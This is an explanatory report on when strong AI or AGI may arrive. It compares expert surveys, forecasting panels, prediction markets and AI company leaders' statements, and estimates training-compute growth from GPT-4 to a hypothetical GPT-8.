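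Anthropic's survey *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among people who don't work in AI. 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Anthropic's staff were far more optimistic about both, but they too were more likely to expect the discovery (91%) than to expect AI to do most of their job (a little over half). A Nobel-level discovery is surely harder than most people's work, but people may underestimate the difficulty because they know much less about a Nobel laureate's job than about their own.

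The gap between the two dates is too large for either to be the profession's settled opinion, since researchers who had worked out when machines could do all human work would give roughly the same answer to both questions. HLMI is still the better guide to strong AI, because a few occupations that are hard to automate, some of them manual, could delay full automation by decades even if a system could do nearly all intellectual work. Strictly, a single hard-to-automate task would delay HLMI in the same way, but the respondents do not seem to have read "every task" so literally.

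### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also asked its questions in two forms. It asked some researchers how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, and others how likely HLMI would be by a fixed date, such as 20 years from now.

Although the two forms ask for the same information, people tend to give later forecasts when they supply the probability than when they supply the year. For example, a researcher might name 2045 as the year by which HLMI is 50% likely, but say 30% if asked how likely HLMI is by 2045. The second answer would put the 50% date well after 2045. This may be because sceptics find it easy to give a low probability but feel foolish naming a year as distant as 2300. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, which probably made the forecasts they collected somewhat earlier. Sarma and colleagues estimate that different framings of the same definition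 can shift a forecast by 10 to 15 years.

AI Impacts combines the two kinds of answer in one forecast. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent provides three points, each a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points, which gives that person's probability for every year, and then averages the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047.

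An average can differ much from the typical respondent's view. If three researchers give HLMI chances of 70%, 60% and 5% by a certain year, the average is 45%, even though two of the three think it more likely than not. Müller and Bostrom instead took the median of the years by which respondents gave a 50% chance. Their 2040 and AI Impacts' 2047 therefore differ in both what they describe and how they were calculated, so the later date does not necessarily mean that AI Impacts' respondents were more pessimistic.

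### Do researchers think current methods will get there?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a report that included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question was about a method, not a date, so this isn't a forecast that strong AI is far away. A researcher could think both that scaling will fail and that somebody will find the missing idea next year. The phrase "current approach" is also unclear. Anyone who took it to mean ever larger pretraining runs had a good case that scaling would fail, since OpenAI had just released GPT-4.5, a very large model that Altman later described as too big. But OpenAI had also been selling reasoning models trained by reinforcement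 learning for several months, and anyone who meant to include those was making a much bolder claim.

Events since then have gone against the bolder claim. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, argued in the same month as the AAAI report that the main drivers of recent progress, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, would keep working through 2028. In October, Todd (2026) concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they had all kept working so far, and that his earlier predictions for the end of 2026 had been too cautious. Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 have also risen from under 1% to about 80%, even in the standard setup. The 76% may still be right, because none of this amounts to doing nearly all intellectual work. But they would need to say which abilities scaling cannot provide, and there are fewer candidates now than when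 they answered.

### How far can we trust these surveys?

When Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, summarised the results of its 2023 survey in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that only 15% of the people invited had responded. The reader suspected that researchers who don't worry much about AI's risks had ignored the survey and would have given different answers.

With a response rate of 15%, roughly 16,000 people did not take part. If they would have given HLMI a 30% chance by 2047 on average, the figure for everyone invited would be 33% instead of 50%. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the people who didn't respond held different opinions. The 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), offered a financial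 reward, which also helps because it attracts people who have no special interest in the subject. The low response rate is a weakness, but we can't tell from it whether 2047 is too early or too late.

Inviting published authors also leaves out people who build AI at companies but don't publish, and who may well expect faster progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. Part of the academics' scepticism may be professional habit. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says academics became wary of predictions after the "AI winters", when the field had a bad name for promising too much. Company researchers have the advantage of seeing new models first.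 But many of them joined because they already expected strong AI soon, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks.

Knowing how to build AI is also different from knowing when it will reach a certain level. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, allowing multiple answers. Cognitive science came first with 48%, artificial neural networks came fourth with 40%, and large datasets got 36%. Every leading model today is a neural network trained on an enormous dataset. Most of these experts did not pick the approach that has since produced nearly all the progress, so they can hardly have had a good idea of how long HLMI would take.

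Researchers today at least know which approach is working, and their recent short-term forecasts have been better than the general public's. Todd found that over 18 months AI experts also did better than superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, but still underestimated progress. Experts are not always more optimistic than superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts on the LEAP forecasting panel expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2030, two years later than the superforecasters did. If researchers also underestimate progress over longer periods, their dates for HLMI are too late.

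The dates are also old by the time most people read them. AI Impacts collected the answers behind the 2047 date in October 2023, and the journal version of the paper appeared two years later. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the most recent large survey of experts. The results of the 2024 survey were still "coming soon" when AI Impacts published the *FAQ* about its methods in October 2025. All four AI Impacts surveys took place before GPT-5 came out, and the 2023 respondents had not seen o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. After little more than a year of progress, the 2023 forecast was 13 years earlier than the 2022 one. Three more years have passed, so the same researchers would probably now give a date well before 2047.

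## When do forecasters, prediction markets and company leaders expect it?

In April and May 2026, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. That is slightly later than the 2047 that researchers gave AI Impacts in 2023, even though LEAP asked only about non-physical work. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI was two to three years away. His forecast is about twenty years earlier than LEAP's, and different definitions explain only part of the gap.

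### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs LEAP. It questions AI scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. In the eighth round of questions, which *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

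- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks;
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as people would cost for the same work.

This is a higher standard than the usual one for strong AI. A system as good as the median lawyer, accountant and programmer would not meet it, and neither would a much better system that its developer used only internally.

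The Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The experts' date of 2050 applies only if it happens, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is lower than 50%:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, if it comes by 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again on the condition that AGI comes before 2100. If the overall chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. By the same method, the overall chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20%. Both figures are rough because they combine medians from different people, but 2057 is a better match than 2050 for the other median dates in this field.

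Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier date of 2047. Members of the public expect slower progress than either group. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2037, seven years later than the experts'.

Another of the panel's forecasts suggests that the strict definition of AGI makes its expected date later. The Institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35% chance of an impact at least as great as agriculture's, compared with about 20% for AGI by the same year. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the first is an average and the second comes from medians. But many of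 the experts seem to think that AI could transform society before it outperforms the best professionals in every office job.

The panel may also be too cautious. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR, which runs this test, reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier round, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, or substantially help to. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with Claude about fourteen years before that deadline. An early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but both results came sooner than the panel's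 dates suggested.

Superforecasters' estimates have already risen considerably. At a 2022 forecasting tournament, they gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and a 20.5% chance by 2050, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The LEAP superforecasters' answers imply a chance of just over 40% by 2050. The two figures for 2050 are not strictly comparable, because the tournament's criterion was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, but LEAP's definition is hardly easier to meet.

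### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with a strong record, mostly on questions about politics and technology that resolve within a year. In January 2023, two months before the release of GPT-4, eight of its members forecast when AGI would arrive. On average they gave a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023).

The group based its definition on a demanding Turing test. The machine competes with people who are more knowledgeable than 95% of the population and can consult experts, while the judges try hard to identify it. To pass, it must persuade at least half the judges that it is more human than at least a third of its human competitors. The forecasters interpreted this loosely, because judges might still identify a system by some trivial giveaway long after it had become extremely capable.

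The eight forecasters' average date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2041, and the median was 2038. Six gave dates between 2034 and 2039, and the other two said 2050 and 2060. A few months earlier, the group had given AGI only a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042. The members said they had since spent more time thinking about the arguments and using the latest systems. They thought that a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan could delay AGI, and that without such a conflict its chance of arriving by 2030 would be roughly a fifth higher.

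*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that Samotsvety's members are more interested in AI than most superforecasters. People who find a technology important may also expect it sooner. The review adds that skill at predicting next year's news might not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. Samotsvety's forecasts are also nearly four years old, so they are a poor guide to what its members would say now.

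### Metaculus and the betting markets

Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner than LEAP's experts do, though the two groups define it differently. As of July, the median Metaculus forecast for the less demanding of the site's two AGI questions was September 2027.

Sources give different dates for a fuller form of AGI. *AGI Timelines* (2026), a newsletter, gave a median of 2031 in February, with a 25% chance of arrival before around the end of 2027. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a personal research page, gave July 2033 for the stronger question that same month. Both dates are far earlier than the 2020 median, which the newsletter reports as 2060.

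Manifold's median, from late 2025, is 2036, which is later than Metaculus's. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, but traders in their best-known AGI markets bet on whether OpenAI will announce that it has developed AGI. According to The Information, those traders gave an announcement in 2026 an 11% to 15% chance. Kalshi's market, which the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare lists as *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, resolves to "Yes" if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI. In April 2026 traders put the chance of such an announcement at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

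The bet would pay if OpenAI announced AGI, even if most experts disagreed, but not if Anthropic or Google built an undisputed AGI first. OpenAI might also have AGI and not announce it, since its agreement with Microsoft requires an expert panel to verify any declaration. The 44% could therefore be higher or lower than the chance of AGI by then. Brockman's remarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra show that the rule could be awkward to apply, because a company's president can say he thinks AGI is here without the company announcing it.

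The prices also imply that the chance of an announcement stays at about 13% a year from 2027 to 2029, as long as OpenAI hasn't already made one. Traders put the chance of no announcement by the end of 2026 at 85%. If there has been none by then, the chance of one in 2027 is 11/85, or about 13%. If there is still none by the end of 2027, the chance for 2028 and 2029 together is 18/74, which is again about 13% a year. We might expect the yearly chance to rise as models improved if traders were mainly forecasting what AI could do, so they may be betting more on when OpenAI will decide to use the term.

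### How individual forecasters have moved

A group's median forecast can change just because different people answer. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, avoids this problem by following named researchers who have published at least two forecasts. FutureSearch defines the milestone as the point when machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but admits that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely.

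Most of these researchers moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved them later, including the superforecaster Peter Wildeford and two members of the AI Futures Project, which models how AI might speed up its own development. Everyone who updated their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. FutureSearch links this latest change to rapid progress at Anthropic.

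Such swings should make us a little suspicious of the dates. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next month already has reason to choose it today. The FutureSearch forecaster concedes this and says he has a feeling about which way his date will move next. The reversals also show that these forecasters respond strongly to a few months of news, so a date from one spring deserves less confidence than its precision suggests.

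### What company leaders have said

On 6 December 2026 Sam Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. It has no agreed threshold, and Altman gave no date. In January 2025 he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, which also left the timing open. His claims have become bolder, but either would be very hard to prove wrong.

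Altman also called for governments to limit how far AI may surpass people, and said he wasn't very confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, would go well. Such limits would delay the most dramatic advances, but they would mainly affect systems much smarter than people, so strong AI could still arrive before they took effect.

Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was two to three years away. Earlier in the year he had said three to five. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, attributes the change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug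 discovery company he also runs. That would be weak support for a forecast about AGI, since a system that is excellent at designing molecules can still be useless at most other work.

His forecasts look less dramatic as calendar dates:

| When Hassabis spoke | What he said | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | As soon as ten years | 2034 at the earliest |
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
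| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis changed his forecast most in the winter of 2024–25. He then kept much the same wording for a year and a half, which pushed the implied dates later. In October he returned to the middle of the range he had given in January 2025. Kanchwala notes that he reportedly gave longer estimates on other occasions in early 2026, so his forecasts varied more than this record shows.

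Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a similar history. According to a reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that something that sounded a lot like AGI was two to three years away, which meant 2025 or 2026. At Davos in January 2025 he again said two to three years, this time for AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", which meant 2027 or the start of 2028. FutureSearch lists him among those whose forecasts moved later between 2025 and 2026.

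In March 2025, his company, Anthropic, told the American government in writing that it expected "powerful AI", with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research wrote that it knew of no other AI company with an official forecast, and explained why it was sceptical. The forecast period has now begun. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence for the mathematical part of the forecast. It is much weaker evidence for biology or engineering, where new ideas usually have to be tested in slow physical experiments.

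Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has been even more optimistic. In April 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years, but no such system existed by April 2026.

Not every company leader gives an early date. According to The Information, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, said in late 2025 that AI able to learn as well as a person would take 5 to 20 years. He has as much to gain from investors' enthusiasm as his rivals do, but his company is looking for new methods, so he also has an interest in saying that the existing ones are not enough.

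### Do company leaders know something that forecasters don't?

Company leaders, like their researchers, see new models first, which 80,000 Hours lists as the main strength of their forecasts. According to its review, the leaders gave AGI roughly a 25% chance in January 2025 of arriving by 2026. But early access helps mainly with forecasts for the next year or two, so it can't explain why a leader expects AGI by 2029 and a LEAP expert expects it by 2050, unless the unreleased models are already close to AGI.

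Leaders also benefit when investors, customers and recruits believe that AGI is near. The reader who quoted Amodei's 2023 forecast argued that these incentives make leaders' dates a "weak data point". This is fair, but the leaders may still be sincere. Like many of their researchers, they may have gone into the business because they already expected AGI soon.

Comparing public and private forecasts would help show whether leaders are exaggerating. If their optimism is salesmanship, employees should give later dates when they answer anonymously, and companies' internal plans should assume slower progress. The evidence so far suggests that the optimism is sincere. In the Anthropic survey described earlier, a little over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do most of their own work by 2030, an uncomfortable thing to believe about one's job. The staff might still be wrong, and the company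 ran the survey itself.

It is hard to tell whether employees are optimistic because of what they see at work or because optimists apply for the jobs. A company could record each recruit's forecast before showing them any unreleased models, then ask again a year later. If recruits then expected strong AI much sooner, access to the models would be a plausible cause, though pressure to agree with colleagues could have the same effect. Forecasts from former employees who no longer hold shares would help to separate these two causes.

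LEAP offers some evidence that insiders don't have a large advantage in forecasting AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy professionals, and the median expert expected much less progress than company leaders did. However, most people who work in industry have never seen an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful comparison because it surveys employees of AI companies separately from economists, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. As these forecasts come due, the results should show whether the employees predict better or are simply more optimistic.

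Timing could also test whether leaders learn important things from unreleased models. If they do, their dates should move before those of outsiders, who would follow once the models came out. In 2026, outsiders seem to have moved before Hassabis. Independent forecasters shifted to earlier dates between January and April, while he was still saying three to five years in June. This is only one case, and much of the spring's progress came from Anthropic, whose unreleased models he presumably couldn't see.

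Bias matters less when we look at changes over time. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project makes this point about Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding. The employees probably overestimate the benefit, but a constant bias can't explain a rapid rise in their estimates. By the same reasoning, we learn more from Hassabis shortening his forecast than from the forecast itself. Amodei forecast "two to three years" twice, more than a year apart, so his forecasts show no such shortening.

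Outsiders can be as optimistic as company leaders. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, describes a survey whose participants gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Outsiders have also been too optimistic about much smaller questions. *2025 in AI predictions*, which checks old forecasts against events, quotes an enthusiast who expected a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The best score it reports is 37.2%. So a wrong early date does not prove that the forecaster had a financial motive.

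Leaders could resolve much of the doubt about their forecasts by making more predictions that people can check soon. For example, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2025 that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for the company's work on coding agents. Meta could show whether he was right by publishing the share of that code written by AI. Until leaders have a longer record of such predictions, it seems reasonable to take them seriously about the next year or two but to give their dates for AGI little extra weight.

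### The forecasts side by side

The dates below follow from different definitions, and some are ranges or probabilities because the source gave no median.

| Source | What has to happen | Date of forecast | Median or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | April–May 2026 | 2050 if it comes by 2100; about 2057 overall |
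| LEAP superforecasters | Same as for LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2047 if it comes by 2100 |
| Samotsvety | AI passes a demanding Turing test | January 2023 | 2038 (average 2041) |
| Metaculus, weaker question | AI passes a Turing test, two exams and an Atari game | July 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | AI passes a two-hour Turing test and harder exams, and assembles a model car | February 2026 | 2031 or 2033, depending on the report |
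| Manifold | AI is as smart as a person | Late 2025 | About 2036 |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | April 2026 | 44% before 2030 |
| Polymarket | OpenAI announces in 2026 that it has developed AGI | Late 2025 | 11–15% |
| Altman | "Singularity", with no agreed threshold | December 2026 | No date |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
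| Anthropic | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Amodei | AI is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2025 | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Musk | AI is smarter than the smartest human | April 2024 | By April 2026 |

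## How much computing power does each GPT generation add?

Each whole-numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) calls GPT-5 the exception to this pattern. While the pattern held, anyone who had used GPT-3 and GPT-4 had some sense of how much a model improved from one generation to the next, and could roughly estimate what the next one would cost. For example, the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed a GPT-7 costing $2 trillion, according to Scene Wiki's *GPT-7*, an index of the blog's topics.

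Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The 100-fold rule then gives about 2 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²¹ for GPT-2. The rule is only approximate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 over the two steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4, an average of 55 to 100 times per step.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 OpenAI found that a network's average error in predicting the next word, which researchers call loss, falls as a power of training compute:

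L = a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers measure by training models of different sizes. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11%, so b is about 0.05. A 100-fold increase lowers it by about 21%. Four such increases, from GPT-4 to GPT-8, would lower it by about 60% if the formula held that far. The formula can't hold forever, because nothing can predict text perfectly, so the loss must level off somewhere.

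Forecasters care about what a model can do, and they can't tell from a 21% lower loss whether it can draft a contract. Some evidence does link computing power to ability. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* notes that OpenAI, when it released GPT-4, reported a predictable relationship between training compute and success on 23 programming problems, over a 100,000-fold range of compute. But nobody has a similar curve for intellectual work in general, so anyone who derives a date for strong AI from computing power has to guess how much strong AI needs. That guess usually affects the date more than the rest of the calculation does.

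### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a company reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from these algorithms. 80,000 Hours uses growth rates of 4 times a year for training compute and 3 times a year for algorithms, so effective compute grows 12 times a year by its figures.

The fourfold yearly growth in training compute comes mostly from higher spending. Each year, spending on training has grown about 2.5 times, chips have become about 1.3 times faster, and adapting them to AI has added another factor of 1.3. These multiply to 4.2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, from November 2026, gives a slightly higher figure of 5 times a year since 2020. That fits its estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year.

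The gain from algorithms is harder to measure because doing so requires comparing two models that perform equally well. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released about two years after GPT-4, is one example. GPT-4's final training run probably cost about $40 million. On the trend that 80,000 Hours describes, an equally good model should have cost about $4 million two years later, and DeepSeek reported spending $6 million. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek-V3 was considerably better than the original GPT-4 and not all of the saving came from algorithms.

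*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that algorithms become 2 to 6 times more efficient each year. Training compute grows 4 times a year, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows 8 to 24 times a year. Over five years, that compounds to between about 33,000 and 8 million times, which makes any precise forecast of effective compute somewhat suspect.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

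The best-known argument of this kind is in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Aschenbrenner's book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He measured progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. He estimated that training compute was growing by about half an OOM a year, or roughly threefold, and that better algorithms were adding about another half. Together, these would put effective compute about five OOMs above GPT-4's by the end of 2027, according to the summary in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026).

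He argued that models had gone from the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that about the same increase in effective compute should bring another jump of the same size. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which meant removing handicaps that kept a model from using its existing abilities, for example by giving a chatbot tools and turning it into an agent. *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024), an abstract for his talk at Stanford, calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

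The comparison with schoolchildren is the weakest part of the argument. GPT-4 could beat most high-school students at university entrance exams, yet the only programming tasks it could complete were ones that take a person a few minutes. If a model doesn't resemble a student, it is hard to say what lies one jump above a student, and there is no particular reason why it should be AGI.

His trend in training compute held up fairly well for the industry as a whole. Greg Brockman told Thompson that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022. About three years later, xAI released Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 24 times GPT-4's compute, compared with the 32 times that his trend of half an OOM a year would have given. Chatbots have also become agents, as he expected. His deadline for AGI is still a year away, but he seems to have been about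 right on how fast models would improve. He was less right about the source of the improvement, at least at OpenAI, which stopped following the 100-fold rule with its next generation.

### How the 100-fold rule broke

Under the rule, GPT-5 should have taken about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at such a model, but it fell far short of that figure. Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times GPT-4, but this estimate was inferred from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI separately estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 35% of their peak speed, those chips would have performed between 1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5 to 24 times GPT-4's total. The hardware estimate is probably better, because Epoch AI says it has more evidence about the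 chips and the length of the run than about the FLOP.

OpenAI didn't have enough chips for a full step, which would have multiplied GPT-4's pretraining compute by 100. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the figures. GPT-4 reportedly took about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 does about three times as much work as an A100, so a full step would have taken about 800,000 H100s for the same time. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments.

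It had also found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until about September 2024, most language models received 100 times more pretraining than post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning used in the reasoning models that followed let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training achieve as much as $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training.

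OpenAI built GPT-5 this way, on a smaller model, and very likely used less training compute than for GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor. OpenAI could in principle have trained a model of GPT-4.5's size the same way, but Epoch AI argues that the experiments and training data would have taken too long while Anthropic was winning customers with better programming models. The reduction applied only to the final training run. OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

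Letting models think for longer further weakened the link between training compute and ability. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that using more compute to answer a question could sometimes make up for a 100-fold difference in training compute. That is a whole GPT generation, although every question needs the extra compute again.

The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow so quickly only because it began as a tiny share of total training compute. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that this growth could not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. 80,000 Hours now says that reinforcement learning accounts for most training compute, so it can grow only as fast as the total does.

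GPT-6 Astra fits that prediction. Fried reported that OpenAI described it to reporters as its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. In its launch post, OpenAI mentions "big bets" on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the chips were from its Grace Blackwell line and that there were plans to bring 400,000 online for whatever comes next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

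OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute, but we can make a rough estimate. If 100,000 of these chips each ran at 35% of their peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for as long as Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run lasted, the total would be between 7 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 30 to 60 times GPT-4's compute. Less precise arithmetic might double it. The 100-fold rule would have given GPT-5 100 times GPT-4's compute and GPT-6 10,000 times, so by that standard Astra is roughly a GPT-5.

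The larger run produced a solid but unspectacular improvement on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. Astra scored 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The best score on this index has been rising by 14 points a year, so the four-point gap is about three and a half months of normal progress. Anthropic's Mythos model is better evidence that larger pretraining runs improve capabilities. It came out well ahead of the trend, and 80,000 Hours says the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run.

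### How much would GPT-8 need?

If "GPT-8" means a level of scale, it lies four 100-fold steps beyond GPT-4:

100 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 100 million

100 million × 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP = 2 × 10³³ FLOP

If computing power grows fourfold each year, a 100-million-fold increase takes about 13.3 years, since 4^13.3 ≈ 100 million. Counting from GPT-4's training in 2022, the largest runs would reach this level around 2035.

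If growth slows to 1.5 times a year from 2029, the largest runs reach GPT-8's level around 2050. Training compute grows about 16,000-fold (4⁷) in the seven years before the slowdown, and the remaining 6,100-fold increase takes 21 or 22 years at the slower rate.

| Growth in training compute | Time for one 100-fold step | GPT-8's level of scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 2.9 years | About 2033 |
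| 4 times a year | 3.3 years | About 2035 |
| 4 times a year until 2029, then 1.5 | 3.3 years, then 11.4 years | About 2050 |

OpenAI is already behind the schedule in the second row of the table. Growth of 4 times a year from 2022 would have produced a training run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, several times the rough estimate for Astra. A model named GPT-8 will very likely appear long before any of the dates in the table, since OpenAI has already used the names GPT-5 and GPT-6 for much smaller increases in computing power.

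Better algorithms could also produce GPT-8's abilities before any model is trained at GPT-8's scale. On 80,000 Hours' figures, effective compute rose about 300,000 times between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Two more jumps of that size would lead to GPT-8, and if effective compute grew 12 times a year, they would take about ten years from 2022. So a model with the abilities that people once expected of GPT-8 might arrive around 2032 with far less than 2 × 10³³ FLOP, if compute and algorithms both kept improving at their present pace.

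### Chips, power and money

A GPT-8 training run of 2 × 10³³ FLOP seems implausible by 2035. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 35% of its peak speed for nine months, it would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. GPT-8 would need about 160,000 such data centres running for the same length of time.

80,000 Hours estimates that a 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP run in 2028 would cost about $6 billion. At the same prices, a run 100,000 times larger would cost $600 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output. If chip performance per dollar rose 49% a year, the cost would fall to about $37 trillion by 2035, roughly a third of today's world output, and to less than $100 billion by 2050. The slower path to GPT-8 is affordable mainly because it gives chips more time to become cheaper.

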